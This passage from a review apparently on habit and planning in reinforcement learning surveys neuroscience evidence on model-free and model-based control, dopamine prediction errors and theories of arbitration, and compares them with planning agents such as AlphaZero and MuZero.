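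In another 2003 experiment, Coutureau and Killcross gave rats long training until they were insensitive to devaluation, then silenced the infralimbic cortex with a drug during the test. The rats now pressed less for the devalued food. They must still have known what the lever produced, even though that knowledge had stopped controlling their pressing before the drug. This counts against Dickinson's suggestion that long training creates habits because the animal's knowledge of the connection fades.

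These experiments show which areas each kind of control depends on, but not what those areas compute. A rat with dorsolateral damage has lost whatever kept intact rats pressing the lever. That could be a stored value, as in Q-learning, or a link between the lever and the press that repetition alone strengthened. One way to decide between them is to find out what signal the area learns from.

### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

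Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and many dopamine neurons run from the midbrain to the striatum. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

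In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that a reward prediction error behaves in the same way. Their version compares the values of situations instead of actions:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the situation the animal was in, V(s′) is the value of the one it has just entered, and r is any reward it received on the way. Let the juice be worth 1 and γ be 1. Before learning, the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light has a value of 1, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when the light comes on, because the monkey moves from a situation worth about 0 to one worth 1. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

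The dopamine signal could drive model-free learning directly. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review of the evidence, the dopamine that follows an unexpected reward strengthens recently active connections onto neurons in the striatum. The animal therefore becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the reward, and it needs no record of what the action led to. The signal is also a single quantity. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that, on this theory, an animal learns only how much reward to expect from a cue, which would be the same for juice and for an equally attractive food. For these reasons, many researchers took the dopamine signal as the signature of model-free learning in the brain.

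But the formula does not specify where V(s) comes from. A monkey that predicted the juice with a model of its surroundings would also value the light at 1 and produce the same three errors. To find out which method supplies the prediction, researchers need a task in which the two give different values.

### Errors about states

A model-based learner also has to correct its mistakes, but the mistakes that matter to its model are about what follows what. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for a signal of this kind, which they called a state prediction error. Its size is one minus the probability that the learner had given to the state it actually reached:

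state prediction error = 1 − P(s′|s,a)

Suppose a player believes that choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time. Reaching the blue screen produces an error of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the pink screen. With a learning rate of 0.1, a visit to the blue screen raises its estimated probability from 0.3 to 0.37 and lowers that of the pink screen from 0.7 to 0.63. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the player wins anything.

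In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher and colleagues scanned people's brains during a task with two successive choices. They told participants what each outcome was worth and kept these values fixed, so participants mainly had to learn where each choice led. State prediction errors correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* found a similar division in 28 people, with state errors in the lateral prefrontal cortex and insula and reward errors again in the ventral striatum.

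These results support the view that the brain has two forms of learning, with different errors in largely different areas. Gläscher and colleagues assumed in their analysis, but did not test, that the reward errors in the ventral striatum came from a model-free learner, so the results do not show that they did.

### Both kinds of value in the ventral striatum

In 2011, Daw and colleagues tested the assumption by scanning their 17 players during the two-step task. In the earlier example, a win on the rare blue screen left A worth 0.7 to a model-free learner and 0.56 to a model-based one, while the pink screen was still worth 0.5. If the player chooses A again and reaches the pink screen, the model-free prediction error is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the error relative to the model-based prediction is 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06.

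Daw and colleagues calculated the model-free and model-based errors for every trial and found that activity in the ventral striatum, on both sides of the brain, reflected a mixture of the two. If the region belonged to a separate model-free system, the model-free error alone should have accounted for its activity, but adding the difference between the two errors explained the activity better. Players who relied more on the model when choosing also had a more model-based signal in the right ventral striatum, though differences in their choices accounted for only 28% of the variation in the signal.

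A weaker pattern appeared in a separate analysis of brain activity at the start of each trial. Activity was higher if the same choice had won on the previous trial, as model-free learning predicts. Across the whole group, activity did not depend reliably on whether the win had followed a usual or a rare transition, but this dependence was stronger in players whose choices were more model-based.

This result is a problem for a clean division between the two systems because a separate model-free learner should have no information about the 70/30 probabilities. Even in a person who also plans, its predictions should come only from past reward, so its errors should not reflect those probabilities either. The result is also odd because a planner does not need errors about total future reward.

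Daw and colleagues suggest that the model may help to train the model-free system. A person would predict reward partly with the model, and the prediction errors would change the stored tendencies to act. The person could later act on the results of earlier planning without planning again. Dyna similarly trains a Q-learner on imagined experience. In Daw and colleagues' proposal, each system can still work alone, which is needed to explain the experiments on rats, but the two exchange information during learning.

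The scans have limits as evidence. They measure blood oxygen, which reflects input from the cortex and local activity as well as dopamine, so the model-based part of the signal may not reflect dopamine at all. The result concerns the ventral striatum, whereas the rat experiments separated two parts of the dorsal striatum. Daw and colleagues saw no sign of that separation in their players.

Direct measurements of dopamine in rats support the same conclusion. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used sensory preconditioning, in which rats first learn that one neutral cue predicts another and only later learn that the second cue predicts reward. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and in the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues before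 any reward was involved. It also tracked ordinary reward errors. When the rats later met the first cue again, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected a value that they could only have inferred, since that cue had never come before a reward. Q-learning does not use errors about neutral cues and could not have given the first cue a value.

Evidence from patients also weakens the link between dopamine and habit. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues discuss Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain. People with the disease rely less on model-based control than healthy people do, and medication that restores dopamine reverses the difference, yet their ability to learn habits is relatively intact. If dopamine served only a model-free habit system, the disease should instead impair habit learning and spare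 model-based control.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in people

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, is active when people judge what an outcome is worth, and researchers often compare it with the rat's prelimbic cortex. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex should therefore impair planning. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

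The first was a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. Ten people with damage to this area, eight with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against a computer. Holton and colleagues measured their strength on the Elo scale used in chess. The median was −66 for people with ventromedial damage, 33.5 for those with other damage and 27.5 for the healthy group. With a gap of 100 points, the weaker player can expect to score about 36% against the stronger one.

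To find out why these patients played worse, Holton and colleagues fitted a planning program to each person's moves. The program searches through possible moves and replies, and scores each position by features such as three pieces in a row. The patients with ventromedial damage overlooked such features more often than either of the other groups. They also looked fewer moves ahead than the patients with other damage, but the difference from the healthy group was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they judged the features they noticed.

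Holton and colleagues gave the two-step task to 30 people with ventromedial damage, 19 with other damage and 20 healthy people, and found no difference between the groups. But the participants were mostly in their fifties and sixties, and even the healthy ones showed no significant model-based influence on their choices, so there was little planning for the damage to disrupt. All three groups responded more slowly after a rare transition, which suggests they had learned where each choice usually led but did not use this knowledge when choosing.

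The game therefore gives the better evidence that this area contributes to planning, though it does not show that a model-based system is located there. The patients' clearest deficit was overlooking things on the board, which could come from poor attention and would hurt even a player who never looked ahead. The study also had only ten patients, and in three of them the damage extended into other areas, including the ventral striatum.

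### Responses triggered by cues

Brain scans of people have given less consistent evidence about the habit system. In the 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, three days of practice made people insensitive to devaluation. Activity in the rear of the putamen, which corresponds to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, increased with training. Later studies found no such increase after extensive practice.

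*Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 41 people, whose plan reviewers had approved before data were collected. The participants learned that each of three shapes, presented as company logos, went with a different fictional currency. Separately, they learned to earn the same currencies by pressing three buttons. When a logo appeared during the test, people pressed the button for the matching currency more often, although they had never practised pressing it in response to the logo. Many researchers have treated this effect as habitual, because in some experiments it persisted after people had eaten their fill of the food they were working for.

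Eder and colleagues then announced that one currency had become worthless and repeated the test. The matching logo no longer had a reliable effect on pressing for that currency, while the effects of the other two logos remained. So the tendency was sensitive to the outcome's current value. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the putamen fell compared with activity during a neutral logo. Some theories link the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to mental control, so its activity should have risen if people still had the habit and were suppressing it.

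The behavioural result is clearer than the scans. Much of the change in brain activity came from the neutral logo, whose meaning had not changed, and Eder and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. The behavioural result challenges the view that a response triggered by a cue must belong to a system that ignores value. It is weaker evidence about habits formed through practice, because the researchers deliberately left out any practice of the response with the logo.

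### Habits as records of repetition

The theory that habit is model-free learning predicts that the brain areas for habit should store values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, propose that these areas store how consistently the animal has performed each action in each situation, whatever came of it. Their account, published in full in 2019, returns to the older idea of a direct link between situation and response and turns it into an algorithm. Each action has a habit strength H between 0 and 1. After every choice, the strength of the chosen action moves towards 1 and the strengths of the others move towards 0:

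H(chosen) becomes H(chosen) + α[1 − H(chosen)]

H(other) becomes H(other) + α[0 − H(other)]

Neither line includes a term for reward. For example, suppose an animal at a junction has turned left for food so often that left has a strength of 0.9 and right a strength of 0.1, and α is 0.1. After eating its fill, the animal turns left out of habit and reaches food it does not want. A Q-learner with the same learning rate would lower its value for turning left from 10 to 9. The habit strength instead rises from 0.9 to 0.91, because the animal has turned left once more.

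Disappointment alone cannot break such a habit. Something else has to make the animal turn right, and each right turn weakens the habit of turning left. In this example, right becomes the stronger habit after six right turns. The habit system also could not have found the food initially. Another system has to choose left because it leads to something good, and the habit system then learns whatever the animal does regularly.

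Miller and colleagues simulated a learner that combined the two systems. Action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, until the researchers swapped the two after 1,000 trials. The value-based system soon preferred B. The habit system kept favouring A until the learner had been choosing B consistently for some time. The same kind of model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation. It also explains why people in choice tasks tend to repeat their previous choice whether or not it won, as Daw and colleagues' players did.

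On this account, model-free and model-based learning belong to the deliberative side because both choose actions by expected reward. Miller and colleagues argue in their chapter that this fits the brain evidence better. Studies of the two algorithms find largely overlapping activity, mainly in the ventral and dorsomedial striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These areas overlap with the circuits for deliberative control, not those for habit. The mixed signal in the ventral striatum would then be less surprising, since it would come from two ways of estimating value within one system.

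### Action prediction errors in mice

If the brain strengthens actions by repetition, it may use an error signal based on the action rather than the reward. The bracketed term 1 − H(chosen) has this form. It is large when the animal does something unusual for the situation and close to 0 when it does what it always does. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine activity in mice that follows this pattern.

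Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, while mice chose between two ports. The mice heard a burst of tones and earned a reward by going to the port on one side if most of the tones were low and to the port on the other side if most were high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction errors. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward.

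The response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in how the mice moved, so it did not reflect movement alone. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because the mouse had no established action for the noise. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the response.

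Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice that had coincided with the stimulation. The stimulation did not push them towards that choice on the same trial, which suggests it affected learning and not movement. It also did not work like a reward, since mice did not prefer a place where they received it. Triggering dopamine release in the tail when the outcome arrived had no effect.

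Greenstreet and colleagues also destroyed the tail of the striatum in eleven mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than ten controls and never performed as well. In mice with an intact tail, briefly disrupting its neurons had no significant effect early in training, and the effect became consistent only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a simulated learner. It kept choosing at random when it had only action errors, since it could only repeat what it already did. It learned the task with reward errors alone, and learned faster with both. If the reward-based tendencies also faded once rewards became predictable, control passed to the repetition system.

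Greenstreet and colleagues' results are the best direct evidence that the brain has the kind of learning signal that Miller and colleagues' theory requires. They do not yet show that the signal produces habits in the technical sense, because Greenstreet and colleagues report no test of whether the mice would keep responding for a devalued reward. The signal's location is also a problem, because Yin and colleagues linked habit to the dorsolateral striatum, and when Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the rear of that region, just in front of the striatum's tail, they found dopamine responses to reward. Other laboratories have found movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the dorsolateral striatum, but have not established that it is an action prediction error.

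### What follows if habits are value-free

If habits store how often an action has been repeated and not its value, model-free value learning is a poor model of habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a review of methods, makes this objection to studies that use model-free learning to measure habits. Such learning depends entirely on what an outcome is worth, while a habit is supposed to be independent of the outcome. The model-free score in Daw and colleagues' two-step task would then measure a simple way of pursuing reward, which would explain why the score has not predicted who keeps working for a devalued outcome.

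The two theories also imply different ways to change a habit. Shenhav explained in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that if habits depend on value, relearning what the outcome is worth should be enough, but if they are value-free, the person has to relearn the behaviour itself.

Evidence from people is mixed. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fitted computational models to people's responses and found that habits grew with the number of repetitions alone. But Gillan and colleagues' results on people who tend to repeat their choices did not support the theory.

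A value-free habit can still be a good guide to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues note that an animal usually begins to repeat an action because it is rewarded, so a record of repetition indirectly reflects what was worth doing over a long period. This record is also more stable than a stored value, because a short run of bad luck does not weaken it. But the habit contains no estimate of reward that a bad outcome could correct. Model-free learning still has a place in this account, because in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulation, reward errors led the learner to the right action before repetition could strengthen it.

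## How planning and habit share control

A habit can favour one action while deliberation favours another, whether the habit stores expected reward or only a record of repetition, and an animal can take only one of the two actions. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe how the two systems can compete or cooperate. When they compete, each system forms its own preference, and something has to settle which one prevails or how much each counts. When they cooperate, one system does part of the other's work, as when someone checks the traffic reports out of habit and then uses them to plan a route home. In a form of cooperation called training, one system supplies examples that the other learns from, so the training affects only later choices.

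Arbitration is the process that determines how much planning and habit each contribute to an action. Theories of arbitration differ mainly over whether it depends on how accurate the two systems are or on whether planning is worth the time and computation it takes.

### Arbitration by uncertainty

A stored value and a planned value both estimate the reward to expect from an action. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, propose that the more reliable estimate controls the action. They measure reliability by variance, the expected squared error of each estimate. This variance includes only uncertainty that more experience could remove. A rat that has learned over thousands of presses that a lever gives a reward half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though it can't predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

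The two estimates are unreliable for different reasons. A model-free value is poor at first because reward takes many visits to spread back to the actions that lead to it. A planner makes better use of a few observations, but its calculation stays imperfect however much it practices because it cannot follow every branch of the tree. Suppose that after 20 trips to the junction, the variance of the stored value for turning left is 9 and that of the planned value is 1. Planning then controls the turn. After 500 trips, the variances might be 0.1 and 0.4, and the stored value takes over.

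This theory would explain why Adams's rats stopped responding to devaluation after long training. It would also explain findings that the amount of training cannot. When rats have to press a lever and then push a flap to reach the food, pushing the flap can stay sensitive to devaluation after pressing the lever has become habitual. The flap is one step from the food, so the planner has little to search and little chance of error. Rats that earn two foods with two actions also stay deliberative for longer, on this theory because they have more values to store and less experience with each.

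The same theory implies that arbitration can give control to the wrong system. After a rat has earned 500 good pellets by pressing a lever, its stored value for pressing is very precise. If the rat is then made ill after eating pellets away from the lever, that value becomes false but stays just as precise, so it keeps control even though planning would have given the right answer.

In 2014 Sang Wan Lee and colleagues proposed a related theory, in which each system's reliability depends on the size of its recent prediction errors. The theory also includes a bias towards the model-free system, because that system takes less effort. According to Kool and colleagues, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex tracks these reliabilities. Both theories assume that the habit system estimates value. If habits record only repetition, as Miller and colleagues propose, they contain no value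 estimate whose variance or errors an arbiter could compare, so arbitration has to use something else, such as the strength of the habit.

### Arbitration by cost and benefit

Planning also uses time and attention that could go to other things. In an experiment described by Kool and colleagues, people had to hold two numbers in memory during some trials of the two-step task, and their choices on those trials showed almost no model-based influence. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation also made choices more model-free. In other studies, people avoided tasks that demand mental control unless the reward was large enough.

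In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed that an animal plans when the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the reward it could have earned in the time spent planning. Suppose planning at the junction takes two seconds and the animal could otherwise earn 0.5 per second, so it gives up 1 by planning. With stored values of 10 for left and 4 for right, the animal turns left unless it plans. Planning improves the choice only if the food on the left has lost its value, in which case the animal turns right and gets 4 instead of 0.

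On an ordinary day, there might be a one-in-ten chance that the food is worthless. The expected gain from planning is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the 1 the animal loses by planning, so it should rely on the stored values. After a large meal, the chance might be one in two. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the loss, so the animal should plan.

The size of the rewards also matters. If every reward were five times as large on a single visit, the expected gain from planning on an ordinary day would rise to 0.1 × 20 = 2, and planning would be worthwhile on that visit too. But if planning could never lead to a better choice, its gain would be zero however large the rewards were.

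To test the theory, Kool and colleagues needed a task in which planning earns more points, because it earns almost nothing extra in the original two-step task. In their new version, each trial starts with one of two pairs of symbols. In each pair, one symbol always leads to second stage A and the other to second stage B, where the player gains or loses points. After a good result from one pair, a planner will head for the same second stage from the other pair, but a model-free learner will not, because it stores a separate value for each symbol. Among 184 people who played this version, those who planned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. Among 197 who played the original, the correlation was 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

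The researchers then told players at the start of each trial whether it was worth the normal number of points or five times as many. In the new task, people planned more when the stakes were high. In the original task, where planning brings no benefit, higher stakes made no difference, so people were not just trying harder whenever more money was available. Arbitration by uncertainty does not predict this result either, because multiplying the rewards does not change the accuracy of either system. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including the possibility of losing points, so a design that changed only the benefit of planning would be a stronger test.

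Cost-benefit theories face a difficulty because deciding whether to plan is itself a calculation, which might take as much effort as planning. If an animal had to plan to make that decision, it would first have to decide whether to do that planning, and so on. Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience whether to plan, by storing the average reward each system has earned in a given task minus the effort it took. The arbiter would then be a model-free learner that chooses between systems instead of actions.

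Both kinds of theory predict that control shifts from planning to stored values with practice, so Adams's comparison of short and long training cannot be used to choose between them. De Wit and colleagues could not produce this shift in people in any of their five experiments, which is a problem for both kinds of theory.

### Conflict between the systems in people

Most analyses of the two-step task add the model-free and model-based values together with fixed weights. In *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, Lei and Solway (2022) asked whether the weights change when the two sets of values disagree. They analysed four datasets from 553 people in total, three from the original task and one from the version in which planning earns more reward.

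Lei and Solway distinguished disagreement about which option is better, which they call action conflict, from disagreement about how much better it is, which they call value conflict. In the earlier example of a win on the rare blue screen, the model-free learner prefers A by 0.2 and the model-based learner prefers B by 0.08. The learners favour different actions, so there is action conflict, and the value conflict is the distance between their preferences, 0.28. Value conflict can also occur when both learners favour the same action but by different amounts.

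Lei and Solway expected planning to gain influence when the two systems favoured different actions and disagreed strongly. This seems to happen when people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, and suppress the automatic tendency to read it. Instead, greater value conflict went with weaker model-based control in all four datasets when the systems favoured the same action, and in three of the four when they favoured different ones. In three datasets, people also seemed to need more evidence before choosing when value conflict was high.

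People may plan less because their stored values clearly favour one option, rather than because of value conflict. In the original task, value conflict had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the strength of the model-free preference, so the data cannot separate their effects. This explanation would fit a cost-benefit theory, because planning is less likely to change the choice when the preference is strong, but it would not explain the added caution. The study shows that fixed weights do not fully describe how people combine the two kinds of value.

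### Planning part of the way

The systems can also contribute to different parts of one decision. A planner can look a few steps ahead and then use stored values for everything beyond that point. Keramati and colleagues called this "planning until habit" in 2016.

How far ahead an animal plans can change what it chooses. Suppose an animal can stay in a nest worth 5 or go through a door to a junction, where turning left leads to food. It has just eaten its fill, but its stored value for turning left is still 10. If it looks only one step ahead, it sees that the door leads to the junction, uses the stored value there, and goes through. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds that the food is now worth nothing and stays in the nest. The animal plans in both cases, but looking only one step ahead leads to the same choice as habit would.

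Keramati and colleagues tested people on a three-step version of the two-step task. Kool and colleagues report that participants' choices looked model-based with respect to the second step and model-free with respect to the third. Under time pressure, their choices looked model-free with respect to both, as if the participants had stopped searching earlier.

An agent can also use stored values to choose a goal, then plan how to reach it. A journalist who has succeeded by getting interviews may set out to get one each morning without considering other goals, but still has to plan how to reach a different person each day. In 2015 Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested for this pattern with a task in which two different symbols usually led to the same blue screen. When a player chose the first symbol, unexpectedly landed on a green screen and won there, the player was more likely to choose the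 second symbol on a later trial. A stored value for the first symbol could not have caused this, and a planner would have known that the win had nothing to do with the blue screen. The win seems to have raised the stored value of aiming for the blue screen.

This makes it harder to classify a whole action as habitual or deliberative. The journalist chooses a route because it leads to the interview, but may keep seeking interviews after they have stopped being useful.

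### Dyna

In the cases so far, both systems affect the choice as it is made. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the model affects choices only by training the stored values beforehand. After each real action, the agent updates that action's stored value and records the resulting reward and next state in its model. It then picks several remembered state-action pairs and applies the Q-learning rule to the reward and next state that the model predicts for each.

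An ordinary model-free learner went through the door four more times after its large meal before it learned to stay in the nest. With Dyna, the same learner can avoid all four trips. After it has imagined the left turn twice, the best action at the junction is turning right, which has a value of 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, one imagined step through the door then lowers the value of that action from 9 to 6.3, and a second lowers it to 4.95. This is below 5, the value of staying in the nest, so the learner stays there on its next real visit without looking ahead.

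The order of the imagined steps matters. If the animal had imagined the door first, nothing would have changed, because the junction would still have had its old value. The method also needs enough time and a correct model. If the animal must act right after the meal, it behaves like any other model-free learner, and if its model is wrong, more imagined practice makes the stored values worse.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Dyna's method background planning because the agent uses its model to improve itself while it is not acting. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to predict and evaluate future actions just before it acts.

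In 2014, Gershman and colleagues looked for background planning in people, in an experiment that Kool and colleagues describe. People first learned that actions A and B led from a starting state to different second states. They then practised the first choice alone and learned that A paid more. Next, they practised the second states alone and learned that the state B led to was better. Finally, they returned to the starting state and could choose freely again, but were told that only the first choice would now earn money.

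A planner who followed that instruction should have ignored the second states and kept choosing A. A Q-learner should also have kept choosing A, because its first choice had never led to the new rewards. But people shifted towards B. Dyna predicts this shift, since imagining B followed by the better second state would raise B's stored value.

The conditions that affected the shift also fit Dyna. A demanding mental task during the third phase reduced the shift, but extra practice or a short rest before the final choice counteracted this reduction. The same task during the final choice had no effect, although it usually disrupts decision-time planning. These results are good evidence that people can change stored values by thinking about experiences they have not had. They do not show how often people do so outside an experiment designed to reveal it.

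### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a board-game program, uses planning both to choose moves and to train a fast policy. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its tree search uses these outputs as a starting point.

The search consists of many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

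score = Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that took this move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of simulations that reached the position, and n is the number of those that took this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update Q for every move on the path.

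Suppose the network gives move X a probability of 0.7 and move Y a probability of 0.2. After 16 simulations, X has been tried 12 times, with an average result of 0.40, and Y three times, with an average of 0.55. With c = 1, X scores 0.40 + 0.7 × 4/13 = 0.62 and Y scores 0.55 + 0.2 × 4/4 = 0.75, so the next simulation tries Y. If Y's results stay high, it might get 60 of the first 100 simulations, against 30 for X and 10 for the other moves. The program uses these shares to choose its move.

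Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the same shares, so next time it gives Y a probability closer to 0.6 before any search. It also shifts the network's estimate of who will win towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves, which become new training examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loop in which search improves the training targets, and training on them improves later searches.

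AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, but its successor MuZero has to learn a model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) explains that one part of MuZero's network turns what the agent has observed into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for positions. MuZero searches through these hidden states. It is trained only to predict rewards, values and the results of its own searches, so its model need not reconstruct what the board or screen will look like.

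### How far the comparison with habit holds

AlphaZero's training resembles practice turning into habit, because the network gradually learns to pick, without searching, moves that once took a long search to find. Its update rule also resembles the one for habits in Miller and colleagues' theory. Their rule moves the strength of a habit towards whatever the animal did, and AlphaZero's moves the network's probabilities towards whatever the search favoured. Neither update contains a reward term, so reward affects the fast process indirectly, through the deliberative process it copies.

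But AlphaZero keeps searching however much it practices, because it has no arbiter that could skip the search and let its fast policy choose the move in a familiar position. Its network also estimates the value of positions, and the search depends on those estimates when it stops before the end of the game. An animal whose deliberation depended this heavily on its habits could not easily use either to correct the other.

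Outcome devaluation shows the difference. Suppose the designers reversed the aim of the game, so that the player who would have won now loses, and did not retrain the program. AlphaZero's search would use the new rule wherever it reached the end of a game, but would rely on outdated values everywhere else. MuZero would do worse because it predicts reward with a network trained under the old aim, so it could search far ahead and still pursue the wrong outcome. The planner at the junction avoids this because it stores where each turn leads separately from what food is currently worth. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually merges these two kinds of information, and they separated them in their 2005 theory to explain devaluation.

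*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for ways of acting that differ from those that produced its training data. The fast policy's move probabilities keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more reliable, but this also limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does.

### How much does search help?

Hamrick and colleagues measured what MuZero gains from search by removing it from different parts of the agent. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small version of Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. On their scale, a random policy scores 0% and the full agent 100%. The scores below are medians over 80 training runs.

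| Where the agent used full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing the targets that train the network | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions afterwards | 100% |

Search during training therefore accounted for most of the improvement. It gave the network better moves to imitate and led the agent into situations it could learn more from. In a separate comparison, search at decision time improved the performance of trained agents by 7.4 percentage points. The gain was much larger in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright.

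Agents seldom needed to search deeply. Those that looked only two steps ahead during training learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Searching far more after training than during it lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because small errors in the model add up over many imagined steps. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, extra search raised the median by only about two points.

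The researchers also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations, often given as its main advantage. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and then tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but performance levelled off well below that of agents trained directly on the new mazes. The search still relied on the network's value estimates and move probabilities, which had not adapted to the new mazes.

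These results suggest that a policy trained by planning can, like a habit, work without most of that planning in a stable environment. They provide less evidence about sudden changes in what an outcome is worth, because the goal of each task stayed the same.

### Agents that learn when to plan

If search adds little in familiar situations, an agent could save time by searching only where it helps. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to decide when to search. It has a fast policy made of four neural networks, a planner with an accurate model, and an arbiter that chooses between the policy and the planner. The networks had learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks in each environment. The more uncertain their combined output, the less likely the fast policy is to choose well. The arbiter receives this uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own last choice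 and a short history of all three.

Each action costs one unit of time, and planning costs an extra half unit for every step of the plan. The arbiter learns by model-free reinforcement learning to reach the goal at the lowest total cost. It did better than any fixed strategy in all five environments:

| Environment | Learned arbiter | Always fast policy | Best fixed planning strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
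| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Navigating an open space | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

Without the uncertainty signal, the arbiter's average cost over the five environments rose from 24.1 to 36.8 (lower is better). When Labiosa and Hanna raised the cost of planning, the agent planned less often. The design thus combines the two theories of arbitration, using uncertainty as the cue for when to plan and the balance of cost and benefit as the aim. The agent also learns when planning is worthwhile instead of calculating it each time, much as Kool and colleagues suggest the human arbiter does.

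In three of the environments, the researchers let the fast policy keep learning from the planner's actions. As it improved, the agent planned less and eventually stopped planning. This resembles practice turning into habit more closely than AlphaZero does, because control passes to the fast process. It would probably have the same weakness. If the goal lost its value, four networks trained on the same old examples could still agree, and the arbiter would get no signal that planning was needed.

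Other recent agents divide control in different ways. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes characters for 3D environments that have a planner and a memory of habits drawn from 571 everyday examples. A formula set by the designers gives habits more weight when a character is stressed, tired or distracted. This makes the behaviour look more human, but the characters do not acquire the habits through practice or learn when planning is worthwhile. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents trained to decide when to write a plan, with a penalty for the length of each plan.

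### Habit and deliberation under one objective

All these agents have a separate mechanism for combining two controllers, or else use both every time. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, instead treat habit and deliberation as two estimates of one hidden quantity, which they call the agent's intention. The habitual intention depends only on what the agent currently sees and has recently seen. The goal-directed intention also depends on an image of the goal. To find it, the agent tries out different intentions and predicts what it would see as a result. It looks for one that minimises the following sum, known as the free energy:

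prediction error + distance from the habitual intention

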